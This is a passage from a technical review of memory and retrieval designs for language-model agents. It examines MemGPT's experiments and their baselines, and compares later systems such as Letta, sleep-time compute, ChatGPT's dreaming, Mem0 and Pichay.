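A year later, *Interleaving Retrieval with Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Knowledge-Intensive Multi-Step Questions* (Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2022) introduced IRCoT for questions that one search can't answer. The paper's example is a question about which country the roller coaster Lost Gravity was manufactured in. The Wikipedia article on the ride doesn't mention the country, so the system has to find the manufacturer, Mack Rides, and then search for that company.

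IRCoT retrieves paragraphs using the question, has the model write one sentence of reasoning, and uses that sentence as the next query. It repeats this until the model gives an answer or reaches eight steps. With GPT-3, the share of relevant paragraphs it found was 11 to 23 percentage points higher than with a single search, depending on the dataset. Answers improved on three of the four datasets. The model's words determine each query, but the program is set to search after every sentence.

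*Active Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, May 2023) describes FLARE, which also uses the model's output to decide when to search. GPT-3.5 first drafted the next sentence of its answer without searching. If every token in the draft had a high enough probability, FLARE kept the sentence. Otherwise it built a query from the draft, either leaving out the low-probability words or turning them into a question, and the model rewrote the sentence with the search results in its prompt. On a set of two-step questions about Wikipedia, FLARE gave exactly correct answers 51.0% of the time, compared with 39.4% for a single search and 28.2% for no search.

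Jiang and colleagues also tried a version closer to MemGPT, in which they used instructions and examples in the prompt to teach the model to write its own search requests. It scored only 42.4% on the same questions. This suggests that prompting may not be enough to make a model search well, although their 2023 model had no special training in function calls, unlike the GPT-4 model in MemGPT.

By 2026, agents that search repeatedly had become common. *Do We Still Need GraphRAG?* (2026) describes the usual loop, in which the model reads what it has found so far at each step and either writes another query or answers. The loop has no step for editing the store. On questions about a collection of documents, *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* (2026) reports 82.2% accuracy for Gemini 3 Pro with a simple keyword-search tool. The same model scored 78.6% with Google's ready-made retrieval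 service, so the gain over this already strong static system was modest.

| Method | Who words the query | When it searches | What the model can write |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static retrieval | The user, sometimes with automatic rewriting | Before answering | Nothing |
| IRCoT | The model, through its last sentence of reasoning | After each sentence, for up to eight steps | Nothing |
| FLARE | The model, through its draft of the next sentence | When a draft contains an unlikely token | Nothing |
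| WebGPT | The model | When the model chooses, up to a limit on actions | Quotes, kept for one answer |
| Repeated search over a fixed store | The model | When the model chooses | Nothing in the store |
| MemGPT | The model | When the model chooses | Working context and archival storage, kept between conversations |

### Is MemGPT's difference in the searching or the writing?

MemGPT differs from these earlier systems mainly in letting the model write to its own external memory. WebGPT let a model word its own queries and decide how often to search nearly two years before MemGPT. MemGPT applied the same kind of searching to an agent's own conversations as well as to documents.

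Without its two editing tools and its tool for adding archival entries, MemGPT would be an agent that searches a log and perhaps some uploaded documents, much like the agents in the table's fifth row. It would still handle the Six Flags conversation, and it could handle the breakup if it searched for the right name. But it could no longer keep a corrected fact in its context window for questions that give no hint that a search is needed.

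Good results on a test of MemGPT don't always show that writing to memory helps. In the paper's document question-answering task, for example, the researchers loaded the documents into archival storage in advance, so the agent only had to search.

### The costs of self-directed search

Each search an agent makes requires another run of the model. Suppose main context holds 6,000 tokens and each search adds a page of 500. An agent that searches three times before answering runs the model four times and processes 27,000 tokens (6,000 + 6,500 + 7,000 + 7,500). A static system that adds one page of results to the same context processes 6,500. Prompt caching reduces the difference in price, but the user still has to wait for the runs to finish one after another. Du estimates that a retrieval pipeline can easily add 200 to 500 milliseconds to a response, not counting extra runs. Yang and colleagues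 recommend letting a model direct the search mainly for rare questions where a correct answer is worth the expense.

More searches don't necessarily lead to better answers. *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (2026) compared agents on the same questions and found that, where they disagreed, the correct ones had made 14 fewer searches on average and found far more of the relevant evidence. Long runs of searches probably meant that an agent was struggling to find what it needed.

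The tools also take up space in the prompt. The MemGPT paper estimates that the system instructions, which include the tool descriptions, take up 1,000 tokens. That is 12% of GPT-4's original 8,192-token window, but only about 0.1% of a million-token window.

A more serious problem is that the model may not search when it should. Static retrieval can return the wrong passages, but it never skips the search. *Beyond Outcome Reward* (2025) lists "No Search" among the failures of trained search agents, in which the model answers from what it learned in training even though the question requires outside information. An agent can also search and then stop too soon, which *MetaRAG* (2026) calls an under-search error. Packer and colleagues saw this in MemGPT, which often stopped paging through results before reaching the end.

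With a personal memory, a user's request may not indicate that the model needs stored information. Du uses the term "memory blindness" for cases where an agent has no indication that an important fact is in storage. For example, a user who mentioned a nut allergy months ago may ask for a macaron recipe without mentioning the allergy again, and the model can write a fluent recipe without searching its memory.

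Always searching can also make answers worse by bringing in irrelevant passages. On a set of yes-or-no questions that require common sense, Jiang and colleagues found that a single search lowered accuracy from 72.9% to 68.6%, while FLARE's selective searching raised it to 77.3%.

One compromise is to run a static search every time and let the model search further if the results are insufficient. The agent in *AMA-Bench* (2026) works this way. In a sample of 200 questions, it judged the first search sufficient for most. It used a keyword tool for 23.5% of questions and a tool for following links between entries for 10.0%. This approach guarantees at least one search, but the model still has to judge whether the results are enough.

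## What did MemGPT's own experiments show?

Packer and colleagues ran four experiments on MemGPT, two with conversations and two with documents. MemGPT recalled details of past chats far more often than the same models did when given a summary of those chats, and it followed chains of lookups that GPT-4 could not follow in a single call. However, the chats were short enough to fit in GPT-4's context window, and none of the experiments clearly tested whether a model writes useful entries to its memory.

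The October 2023 and February 2024 versions of the MemGPT paper report the same four experiments, but the main comparison differs greatly between them.

### Recalling details from past chats

In the first experiment, called deep memory retrieval, an agent answers a question about an earlier conversation. The conversations come from Multi-Session Chat, a dataset from Xu, Szlam and Weston's *Beyond Goldfish Memory* (2022). They paid crowdworkers to play invented characters and chat over several sessions, as if hours or days had passed between them. The test conversations have five sessions and average about 66 messages. Different workers could play the same character in different sessions, so crowdworkers also wrote short summaries of what each character had revealed. Packer and colleagues call these summaries gold personas and treat them as the correct description of each speaker.

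The researchers then added a sixth session with a single question. They had a language model read the personas and an old chat, then write the question and its answer, and they told it not to write any question answerable from the personas. In the example they gave it, two people plan to go surfing and then eat at a Taco Bell by the beach. A good question asks for the name of the place where they had lunch, and a bad one is "Do you like surfing?"

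MemGPT had all five sessions in recall storage and had to search them. The baseline was the same model with a summary of the five sessions in its prompt and no way to search. A language model acting as judge decided whether each answer agreed with the reference answer. These are the February 2024 results:

| Model | Correct with a summary | Correct with MemGPT |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 38.7% | 66.9% |
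| GPT-4 | 32.1% | 92.5% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 35.3% | 93.4% |

Packer and colleagues also compared the wording of the answers using ROUGE-L, which finds the longest sequence of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with or without gaps. They reported its recall:

recall = words in the shared sequence / words in the reference answer

Suppose the reference answer is "a shell necklace" and the agent says "I got so much stuff there, including that shell necklace". The shared sequence, "shell necklace", contains two of the reference's three words, so recall is 2/3. Precision divides by the length of the agent's answer instead, so it is 2/10. Recall therefore doesn't penalize long answers. GPT-4's recall rose from 0.296 with a summary to 0.814 with MemGPT.

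Large gains like these would be expected if summaries lose detail. The question-writing instructions probably increased the gains, because they produced questions about incidental facts that a description of a person leaves out, and a summary of the chats is likely to omit many of the same facts.

### How a 3-point lead became a 60-point lead

In October 2023, Packer and colleagues also tested a stronger baseline that gave the model a summary of the first four sessions and the full text of the fifth.

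| What GPT-4 had to work with | October 2023 | February 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| A summary of all five sessions | 63.0% | 32.1% |
| A summary of four sessions and the fifth in full | 79.2% | Not reported |
| MemGPT, with all five sessions in recall storage | 82.4% | 92.5% |
| MemGPT's lead over the best baseline | 3.2 points | 60.4 points |

MemGPT's lead grew by 57.2 points. Leaving out the stronger baseline accounts for 16.2 of them, and MemGPT's own improvement for 10.1. The other 30.9 come from the drop in GPT-4's score with a summary, which fell by roughly half. The February version does not mention the earlier figures or explain the drop.

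The October lead was also too small to establish that MemGPT was better. The test has 500 conversations, so 3.2 points is 16 questions. If we treat the two runs as independent samples, the standard error of the difference is about 2.5 points, so a lead of this size could easily be due to chance. Packer and colleagues nevertheless wrote that MemGPT "significantly outperforms" both GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. On the version of ROUGE-L that combines precision and recall, MemGPT scored 0.173 and GPT-4 given the full last session scored 0.171. For ROUGE-L, the February version reports only recall.

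In the October version of the paper, GPT-4 scored 16 points higher when given one full session. Neither version includes a baseline showing how it would have done with all five.

### Did the chats need an external memory?

The full text of these conversations would have fitted in GPT-4's window several times over. Xu and colleagues give an average context of 1,614 tokens for their dataset. Maharana, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Very Long-Term Conversational Memory of LLM Agents*, counted 1,226 tokens for the same dataset's four-session conversations, which suggests roughly 1,500 for five sessions. Even at the MemGPT paper's estimate of 50 tokens per message, 66 messages would be 3,300 tokens. GPT-4's window held 8,192 tokens, and GPT-4 Turbo's held 128,000.

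MemGPT would not have needed to remove any of this text. With 1,000 tokens of instructions and 3,300 tokens of conversation, main context would hold 4,300 tokens, well below the 5,734 at which GPT-4 would get its first memory-pressure warning under the paper's example settings. The researchers had to keep the old sessions out of the context window to make the agent search.

In January 2025, Zep, a company that sells memory software in competition with Letta, ran the missing baseline by giving GPT-4 Turbo the whole conversation along with each question (Rasmussen, Paliychuk and colleagues, 2025, *Zep*). The model answered 94.4% of the questions correctly.

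| System | Who ran it | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recursive summary | Packer and colleagues | 35.3% | Not tested |
| Session summaries | Rasmussen and colleagues | 78.6% | 88.0% |
| MemGPT | Packer and colleagues | 93.4% | Not tested |
| Whole conversation in the window | Rasmussen and colleagues | 94.4% | 98.0% |
| Zep | Rasmussen and colleagues | 94.8% | 98.2% |

The two groups used different releases of GPT-4 Turbo, from November 2023 and April 2024, and probably different prompts, so a one-point difference between their results means little. Zep's lead over MemGPT is 1.4 points, or seven questions, and its lead over including the full conversation in the prompt is two questions. Zep had a commercial interest in beating MemGPT, but its full-context result is easier to trust because it makes Zep's own product look nearly unnecessary on this test too.

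The two summary baselines scored 43 points apart, even though both used a version of GPT-4 Turbo. A summary baseline's score evidently depends a great deal on how the researchers write the summaries and prompt the model. MemGPT would have led Zep's summary baseline by about 15 points.

Showing the original baseline only a summary is a fair way to simulate a much longer history that overflows the model's context, but the actual log is short enough to make the search too easy. At ten results a page, as in the paper's archival example, the entire log would take up seven pages. An agent with years of messages has to find the right one among many similar ones, and this experiment did not test how well it would do this.

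Rasmussen and colleagues also criticized the questions. Each asks for a single fact in a single turn, and some use descriptions that never came up in the chat, such as a "weird hobby" that nobody had called weird. They couldn't reproduce MemGPT's result with GPT-4o mini and blamed missing details in the published method. Zep concluded in its announcement of the results that the transcripts were too short and simple to challenge current models. *Convomem Benchmark* (2025) makes a similar complaint about the longer test that Maharana and colleagues built.

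### Unequal instructions

Packer and colleagues print the instructions for each system in the appendix to the February version. They told the baseline to reply "NO ANSWER" if it did not have enough information, and otherwise to give only the answer. They told MemGPT to reply with "a best guess" based on its core memory and its searches.

Every question had an answer, so the baseline scored nothing when it abstained, while MemGPT could be right when it guessed. A real assistant whose summary lacks the fact would often do better to abstain. Neither version of the paper reports how many of the baseline's failures were abstentions.

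The February scores suggest there may have been many abstentions. When both models were given a summary, GPT-4 scored lower than GPT-3.5 Turbo, 32.1% to 38.7%, although in October it had scored higher, 63.0% to 56.2%. GPT-4 may have followed the instruction to abstain more strictly. This is a guess, but it would also help explain why the more capable GPT-4 Turbo scored below GPT-3.5 Turbo.

The judge had instructions to be "generous" and accept any answer that touched on the same topic as the reference, which favored long answers. If the correct answer was a shell necklace, the judge was supposed to accept a list of a surfboard, a mug, a necklace and some coasters. MemGPT could give a list like that, but the baseline had instructions to reply with the answer alone.

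Unequal instructions can't explain all of the results. Packer and colleagues reported a ROUGE-L recall of 0.743 for MemGPT in October, and 0.814 in February with GPT-4, so its answers usually contained most of the words in the reference. Zep's full-context result also shows that a model can get nearly all the questions right when it has the original text. But the unequal instructions make it uncertain how badly the summary baseline really did.

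### Opening a new conversation

The second experiment tested whether an agent uses what it knows about someone without being asked. The agent had to write the first message of a new session, which Packer and colleagues scored by its similarity to the statements in the user's gold persona. In their example, the user is studying for the LSAT, the entrance exam for American law schools, and loves coffee and tea. The human player opened by asking for the date of the exam, whereas MemGPT's greeting mentioned tea, coffee and the LSAT.

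The October version compared MemGPT with and without two of its memory stores. The scores below measure similarity to the closest persona statement, average similarity to the three closest, and similarity to the human player's opener.

| Similarity to | Human player | MemGPT with both stores | MemGPT without recall storage | MemGPT without working context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closest statement | 0.823 | 0.817 | 0.820 | 0.749 |
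| Closest three | 0.787 | 0.787 | 0.790 | 0.738 |
| Human opener | 1.000 | 0.760 | 0.762 | 0.737 |

Without working context, the agent wrote vague greetings, such as an invitation to "dive into the world of shared ideas". The facts about the user were in recall storage, but MemGPT generally didn't search it before writing an opener. Giving the agent recall storage as well as working context also made no useful difference. This is the paper's clearest result on the value of always-visible text, because it compares versions of the same system, and the version without that text did worst on all three scores.

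The scores measure how closely a message resembles the persona, which is only loosely related to how engaging it is. Packer and colleagues observed that MemGPT's opening messages were longer than the human-written ones and covered more of the persona. A message that lists several of someone's interests might score well and still be tiresome to receive. The paper reports no ratings from readers.

In February, Packer and colleagues replaced this comparison with one between models. The score for the closest statement was 0.830 with GPT-3.5 Turbo, 0.868 with GPT-4, 0.857 with GPT-4 Turbo and 0.800 for the human openers. They kept the sentence about the importance of working context, although the new table has no version without working context. The human openers also average 0.800 for the closest three statements. Under the October definitions, the two human scores could match only if the three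 closest statements were equally similar to the opener in every conversation, so the figure may be an error or the definition may have changed.

Neither version says outright who filled working context for this experiment. There are two possibilities:

- *The researchers put the gold persona there.* The model then had in front of it the same statements that the researchers used for scoring, and a high score shows only that it used them.
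- *The agent wrote its own notes.* The researchers would have had to replay the old sessions to MemGPT, since the original chats were between people, and let it save what it considered important. A high score would then be evidence that the notes were good.

The October text fits the first possibility better. Packer and colleagues describe working context here as "storing persona information", say in a caption that an opener should draw on "the provided persona information", and don't mention a replay. For one row of their recall experiment, they placed the gold persona in core memory themselves, but they marked that row as having access to the correct persona. The table of openers has no such mark, so the question remains open.

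If the researchers did supply the persona, the experiment supports keeping facts about the user always visible but doesn't show whether a model can choose those facts. In the recall experiment, adding the gold persona to core memory raised MemGPT's accuracy only from 82.4% to 84.0%. Keeping facts visible seems to have mattered much more for openers, where nothing prompted a search, than for direct questions about the past.

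### Answering questions from Wikipedia

The third experiment used questions from NaturalQuestions-Open, a collection of Google queries that Lost in the Middle also used. The researchers loaded embeddings of Wikipedia passages into archival storage, and MemGPT had to search them. Each baseline received the passages that a single similarity search ranked highest for the question, up to 200 of them in the February chart. When the passages did not fit in the context window, the researchers shortened each one.

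The correct article often ranked below the first dozen results. A baseline given only a few passages therefore could not answer many of the questions, and GPT-4's accuracy rose as it received more passages. Shortening the passages eventually lowered accuracy, because it could remove the sentence containing the answer.

MemGPT sometimes stopped searching too soon, after a few pages of results, and asked the user to help narrow the search. That might be sensible in a real conversation, but the experiment had no user to reply, and Packer and colleagues counted the question as a failure. They expected better instructions to help. The February prompt tells MemGPT that the answer is always in archival storage and that it should keep searching, but they still observed that it often stopped early.

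In the October version of the paper, MemGPT's average accuracy was lower than GPT-4's and higher than GPT-3.5's. Packer and colleagues attributed the gap with GPT-4 partly to MemGPT's long instructions, which left less room for passages. In the introduction to that version, they claim that MemGPT outperforms existing approaches in both conversation and document analysis. In document analysis, it did so on the key lookups described below but not on these questions.

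Both versions emphasize that MemGPT's accuracy stays level as the number of retrieved documents grows. This almost follows from the design, because the chart's horizontal axis sets how many passages the baselines receive, while MemGPT searches the whole collection at every point. The flat line shows that MemGPT avoids the loss of accuracy caused by shortening passages, but a system that always reads the same twenty passages would also produce a flat line.

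The experiment also used only 50 questions. With that few, a measured accuracy of 50% has a 95% margin of error of about 14 percentage points, so only large differences between the systems would be reliable.

The February prompts also contradict each other. Packer and colleagues told the baselines that the reply "INSUFFICIENT INFORMATION" would count as correct if the passages did not contain the answer, but they told the judge to mark that reply as incorrect. A baseline therefore lost the point if it followed its instructions when the search had not found the answer. MemGPT's instructions did not include that reply as an option.

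### Following a chain of keys

MemGPT won most decisively in the fourth experiment. The researchers generated 140 key-value pairs, in which every key and value was a long random identifier. In the ordinary version of the task, a model receives a key and returns its value. In the nested version, a value can itself be a key, so the model must keep looking up values until it reaches one that is not a key. The researchers tested zero to four levels of nesting, with 30 different orderings of the pairs.

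In the paper's example, the user asks for the value of a key beginning with 831. MemGPT searches for that key and finds a value beginning with 5b8, then searches for that value and finds one beginning with f37. A search for the f37 identifier returns only the pair in which it is the value, so MemGPT treats the chain as finished and gives the f37 identifier as the answer.

GPT-3.5's accuracy fell to 0% at one level of nesting, usually because it returned the first value. GPT-4 reached 0% by three levels in the February version and by four in the October version. The number of levels did not affect MemGPT with GPT-4. The small sample matters less here than in the Wikipedia experiment, because a model that gets 0 out of 30 correct is unlikely to have a true success rate above about 10%.

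This experiment mainly shows the benefit of running a model several times. All 140 pairs came to about 8,000 tokens, which the researchers chose to match GPT-4's context window, and GPT-4 Turbo's window was about 16 times that size. The baselines therefore failed even though they had all the necessary text in context. They had to produce the final value in one call, whereas MemGPT could do one lookup per call and was explicitly instructed to continue until it had verified that the value was not a key.

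This experiment can't separate the effect of storing the pairs outside the context window from the effect of taking several steps. A useful control would have kept the list in the prompt and had a simple program call GPT-4 repeatedly, asking for one lookup each time. This might have worked, since Packer and colleagues report that GPT-4 did well on single lookups.

### Did any experiment test what the model wrote?

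In at least three of the four experiments, the text the agent needed was already available when it started, so it did not have to write to its memory.

| Experiment | Text the agent needed | How the text got there |
|---|---|---|
| Deep memory retrieval | Old messages in recall storage | The researchers supplied human chats; in normal use, MemGPT logs messages automatically |
| Conversation openers | Facts about the user in working context | Not stated |
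| Wikipedia questions | Passages in archival storage | The researchers loaded them |
| Nested keys | Pairs in archival storage | The researchers loaded them |

An agent with only a search tool could have done everything that the recall, Wikipedia and key-lookup experiments required. Their results support letting a model search repeatedly and keeping the original messages, but they don't show that a model saves the right facts, responds well to a memory-pressure warning or corrects an entry when a fact changes. The paper illustrates those abilities with conversations such as the one about James, but it does not measure how often a model succeeds at them.

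The researchers could have tested the writing tools with the same dataset. They could have replayed each chat message by message, let MemGPT write to working context and archival storage, and then asked the questions with the log switched off. A second run with the log available and the writing tools switched off would have shown which helped more. The test would also have needed questions about facts that changed between sessions, since MemGPT can use a permanent log to answer questions about facts that stay the same.

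### How much depended on GPT-4?

MemGPT's benefits depended heavily on the model running it. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, it answered 66.9% of the recall questions correctly, about 26 points lower than with GPT-4. That was still much better than GPT-3.5 Turbo did with a summary instead of MemGPT. MemGPT also did significantly worse with GPT-3.5 on the Wikipedia questions, which Packer and colleagues attributed to that model's weakness at tool calls. Llama 2 was also weak at tool calls, and neither version of the paper gives a score for MemGPT with Llama 2.

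Besides making valid calls, the model had to make enough of them. GPT-4 Turbo could evidently use the tools, since it matched GPT-4 on the Wikipedia questions and slightly beat it on recall. But on the nested keys, MemGPT began to fail at two levels with GPT-4 Turbo, as it did with GPT-3.5, because the model stopped after too few lookups. GPT-4 Turbo did worse than GPT-4 on this task with MemGPT, although it did better without it.

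By August 2025, Letta (2025) could run a searching agent on GPT-4o mini, a small model, but still restricted the agent's choices because the model was relatively weak.

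## In later designs, who decides what is written, and when?

In MemGPT, the model that talks to the user also decides, during the conversation, what to save. Some later designs keep this arrangement. Others give the writing to a second model process that runs between conversations, or to a fixed pipeline that calls a model after every exchange. In still others, the surrounding software keeps everything and moves text out of the context window by rule, so the model has much less to save. ChatGPT in late 2026 relies mainly on a background process but can also save entries during a chat.

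### The acting agent, during the task

Letta has released three versions of its agent. The first, `memgpt_agent`, follows the 2023 paper. The second is `memgpt_v2_agent`, and the third and current version is `letta_v1_agent`. Letta's *Agent architecture naming history* explains that the numbering restarted because the company had changed its name from MemGPT to Letta.

| | `memgpt_agent` | `memgpt_v2_agent` | `letta_v1_agent` |
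|---|---|---|---|
| How the agent replies | `send_message` tool | `send_message` tool | Ordinary text |
| What happens after a successful tool call | The agent stops unless it requested a heartbeat | The agent stops unless it requested a heartbeat | The model runs again |
| Background memory agent | No | Yes | Optional |

The second version also added tools for opening and searching files, and it replaced the separate conversation and archival tools with a single `recall` tool. A new `memory_rethink` tool reorganizes memory blocks, whereas the original tools could only add a line or swap one phrase for another.

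The third version dropped heartbeats and `send_message`, which date from a time when models had no built-in reasoning. Letta explains that MemGPT added two arguments to every tool, one for the model's reasoning and one for requesting a heartbeat. Each tool call therefore also made the model write out its thoughts and choose whether to continue. By 2025, AI companies were training models to reason, call several tools in a row and stop by themselves. Letta argues that a model works best in a loop that resembles its training, and says the new design performs significantly better with GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet. The announcement gives no figures. (Letta's naming history dates this version to early 2025, which is probably too early, since GPT-5 came out that August and Claude 4.5 Sonnet in September.)

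By default, MemGPT stopped after a tool call. In the new loop, the model runs again after every tool call and stops when it responds without making one. This makes it easier for an agent to run too long, and Letta's *Architecture migration guide* includes advice for agents that make too many tool calls or loop forever.

Letta lists three losses:

- Models without built-in reasoning no longer write out their thoughts before acting. With models that do reason, developers often can't read the full reasoning, edit it or pass it to another company's model.
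- Agents no longer know about heartbeats, so a developer who wants to wake an agent on a timer has to explain the arrangement in the prompt.
- Developers can set rules for the order in which an agent calls its tools, but these rules no longer cover replies, because a reply is no longer a tool call.

Letta also says its software can now run models that can't call tools. Such a model could hold a conversation but couldn't edit its own memory.

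The new version keeps most of the memory system. Memory blocks work as before, the archival and recall tools are unchanged, and the `core_memory_` tools now have names beginning with `memory_`. Developers who move an old agent to the new version have to clear its message queue, because the old `send_message` calls can make the import fail. The agent then starts without its recent conversation but keeps its memory blocks, including anything it saved there from that conversation. Letta suggests including a brief reminder of recent events in the first message.

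The acting agent has its current goal in context, and a fact it saves to a memory block is available in its next call. But it has to identify facts worth saving while also working on its main task. The default prompt for `letta_v1_agent` describes memory blocks and the agent's ability to edit them, but includes no guidance on when to do so.

### A background memory agent, between conversations

The research behind Letta's background agent appears in *Sleep-time Compute* (Lin, Snell and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Letta and Berkeley that shares several authors with MemGPT. The paper notes that an assistant often has the relevant text, such as a codebase or an old conversation, long before anyone asks about it, and suggests that the model could use that idle time to think.

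Normally a model receives a question *q* and some context *c* together, and spends up to *B* tokens working out an answer *a*:

*T*(*q*, *c*; *B*) → *a*

With sleep-time compute, the model first rewrites the context without knowing the question. It later answers from the rewritten version *c*′ with a much smaller budget *b*:

*S*(*c*) → *c*′, then *T*(*q*, *c*′; *b*) → *a*

In the paper's implementation, the background agent calls a tool named `rethink_memory` as many times as it needs. Each call combines one existing memory block with the agent's current notes to produce a new version of the notes. The agent has instructions to favor new information over old, draw all the conclusions it can and, when uncertain, write down the most likely facts. The notes can therefore contain inferences that no user stated.

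Lin and colleagues tested this on 7,500 grade-school word problems and 60 problems from AIME, a difficult American high-school math competition, splitting each problem into a context and a question. One AIME context describes a game in which Alice and Bob take turns removing one or four tokens from a stack, Alice goes first, and whoever takes the last token wins. The question, which arrives later, is how many starting stacks of up to 2,024 tokens let Bob force a win. A model could work out in advance that Bob wins whenever the number of tokens leaves a remainder of 0 or 2 when divided by 5. It would then only have to count those numbers to get the answer, 809.

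On both sets, models that prepared in advance needed about one-fifth as many tokens after the question arrived to reach the same accuracy. More preparation raised accuracy further, by up to 13% on the word problems and 18% on AIME, although five parallel sets of notes generally worked better than ten. OpenAI's o1 gained little. When the models could use many tokens after seeing the question, those without notes did slightly better on the word problems. Lin and colleagues suggest that the notes contained distracting material.

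Preparation only saves money if several questions share a context. The researchers generated extra questions for each word problem and found that with ten questions per context, the average cost per question fell by a factor of 2.5. This calculation assumes that a token generated while the user waits costs ten times as much as one generated in advance. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the notes take 10,000 tokens to write and cut each answer from 1,000 tokens to 300:

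| Questions about the same context | Cost per question without notes | Cost per question with notes |
|---|---|---|
| 1, with waiting-time tokens at ten times the price | 10,000 | 13,000 |
| 10, with waiting-time tokens at ten times the price | 10,000 | 4,000 |
| 10, with all tokens at the same price | 1,000 | 1,300 |

A developer who pays one price for all tokens might save no money in this case, though users would still get faster answers.

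The notes helped more when the question was easier to predict. Lin and colleagues measured predictability by the probability that another model, Llama 2 70B, assigned to the question after reading the context. They also tried a more realistic task, in which an agent explored a code repository in advance and then had to implement a new feature that touched at least three files. At low budgets, it needed about a third fewer tokens after receiving the request than an unprepared agent, but at high budgets the unprepared agent did better. The score measured only whether the agent edited the right files, because the researchers had no ready-made tests for the code.

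These experiments show that thinking ahead can help, but they are weak evidence about memory. Each math context was a short text that never changed, so the agent did not have to pick out the important facts or correct outdated ones. The experiments also did not test a version in which the acting agent edited its memory during the task, so they can't show that a background agent writes better entries.

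OpenAI has used a similar process, which it calls dreaming, in ChatGPT since April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, which introduced a new version in June 2026, the system that preceded dreaming wrote memories only during a conversation and relied on strong cues, such as a user asking ChatGPT to remember an upcoming trip. It forgot whatever it hadn't written down, and its saved memories went stale.

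Dreaming goes through many past conversations and combines them into an updated memory. In one of OpenAI's examples, the user has a trip to Singapore planned for July, and the background process later updates the memory entry to record that the user went there in July 2026. An agent that writes only in response to messages could easily miss this change, because the end of a trip doesn't trigger a message. MemGPT's timers could in principle have triggered such an update, but something would still have had to prompt the model to look for outdated entries.

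Neowin's *OpenAI is rolling out a major upgrade to ChatGPT memory* lists the results of OpenAI's internal tests:

| What OpenAI measured | 2025 system | 2026 system |
|---|---|---|
| Recalling facts about the user | 67.9% | 82.8% |
| Following the user's preferences | 55.3% | 71.3% |
| Staying correct as time passes | 52.2% | 75.1% |

The largest gain is in handling the passage of time, which is consistent with the aim of fixing stale entries. But the 2025 system already combined saved memories with an early version of dreaming, so the figures compare two background processes. They provide little evidence about whether background writing is better than writing during the chat.

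The computation required seems to have been the main obstacle to offering dreaming more widely. OpenAI says it could offer free users a good enough version only after it cut the computation needed to serve them by a factor of about five.

### A fixed pipeline, after every exchange

Mem0 is a company that sells memory software, and its original design takes the timing of writes away from the model. Chhikara, Khant and colleagues (2025), in *Mem0*, describe these steps:

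1. After each exchange, the program builds a prompt from the two new messages, the ten messages before them and a summary of the whole conversation.
2. A model extracts any facts worth keeping from the new messages.
3. For each fact, the program finds the ten existing entries with the most similar embeddings.
4. A model compares the fact with those entries and chooses an operation. ADD creates an entry, UPDATE adds to an existing one, DELETE removes an entry that the new fact contradicts, and NOOP changes nothing.
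5. The program carries out the operation.

A separate process refreshes the summary from time to time. A model still decides which facts are worth keeping, but the system prompts it to do so after every exchange, whereas a MemGPT agent can skip this step. The model that answers the user neither refreshes the summary nor chooses which facts to keep.

Suppose the memory contains the entry "Lives in New York", and the user mentions a recent move to San Francisco. The model extracts the fact "Lives in San Francisco", and the search returns the old entry. Each operation would leave a different memory:

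| Operation | What the memory contains afterwards |
|---|---|
| ADD | Both "Lives in New York" and "Lives in San Francisco" |
| UPDATE | "Lives in San Francisco" |
| DELETE | Neither city |
| NOOP | "Lives in New York" |

The paper's rules point to DELETE, because the new fact contradicts the old one. But the published pseudocode for DELETE only removes the old entry and never adds the new fact, so the memory would end up with no city. UPDATE would give a better result, but the pseudocode replaces an entry only when the new text contains more information, and "Lives in San Francisco" doesn't obviously contain more than "Lives in New York". The working software may have handled this case better.

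Mem0 abandoned this method in April 2026. The company says in *Introducing The Token-Efficient Memory Algorithm* (2026) that overwriting sometimes erased key information and deletion sometimes removed facts that would have been useful later. The new version makes a single model call that can only add entries. After the move, the memory contains both cities, so an assistant can work out that "your old neighborhood" means somewhere in New York. The new version also records what the assistant did, such as booking a flight, which the old version often left out.

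According to Mem0's *Platform*, a guide for customers switching to the new version, the change cut median extraction time from about two seconds to one. The guide also warns that the number of entries will now keep growing. Customers who need to limit the number can set expiry dates or delete entries through their own code.

Keeping old memories instead of overwriting them moves the hard decision from writing to reading, because the search now has to rank the current city above the old one, using similarity, keywords and the names of people and places. Mem0 reports much higher benchmark scores for the new version, but it changed the search at the same time, so the scores don't show how much it helped to stop overwriting. Contradictions are still a problem, and resolving them was the new version's weakest category on one benchmark with million-token histories.

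The computation a pipeline uses to write memories is easy to overlook. Chhikara and colleagues report that Mem0 took a median of 0.7 seconds to search its memory and answer a question, compared with 9.9 seconds when the model read the whole conversation. Those times exclude the model calls that wrote Mem0's entries. A system that just keeps the conversation doesn't need those calls.

### The surrounding software, when the window fills

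Pichay, the system Mason built for coding agents, mainly manages what leaves the context window. It sits between the agent and the model provider and edits each request. The agent's software still has the full history, so nothing is lost when Pichay removes text.

Pichay's basic rule removes the result of a tool call once it is more than four user turns old, if it is larger than 500 bytes. In place of a removed file, Pichay leaves a one-line note with the file's name and size and an instruction to read the file again if needed. Models seem to need no further instructions to use these notes. When a new instance of a model resumed a session containing some of them, it wrote that it would re-read the files it needed before starting work.

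If the model repeats a tool call whose result Pichay has removed, Pichay counts this as a page fault and keeps that file in the window for the rest of the session, unless the file changes. This is a simple way to learn from mistakes, because a file the model had to fetch again is likely to be one it uses often. Mason gives the example of a plan that the model read at the start of a session and needed throughout, even though it looked like the least useful text in the window by age alone.

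Pichay gives the model some control over what is removed from its context window. It does nothing below 60,000 tokens. Between 60,000 and 100,000, it shows the model how full the window is and which items are largest, and the model can release items, summarize them or mark them to be kept. Above 100,000, it starts removing text automatically. Pichay's notices resemble MemGPT's memory-pressure warning, except that the model can also choose which text to remove.

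Mason tested the rule by replaying 29 recorded sessions and reports 354 page faults in about 1.39 million removals, or 0.0254%. This rate is probably far too low. The model's actions in a replay are already fixed, and when they were recorded, the model had little reason to reread a file that was still in its window. The removals also average about 48,000 per session, which suggests that Mason counted the same text again each time the agent resent its history. In the ordinary live session with 15 removals, only four of the removed items were files, and the model asked for one of them back.

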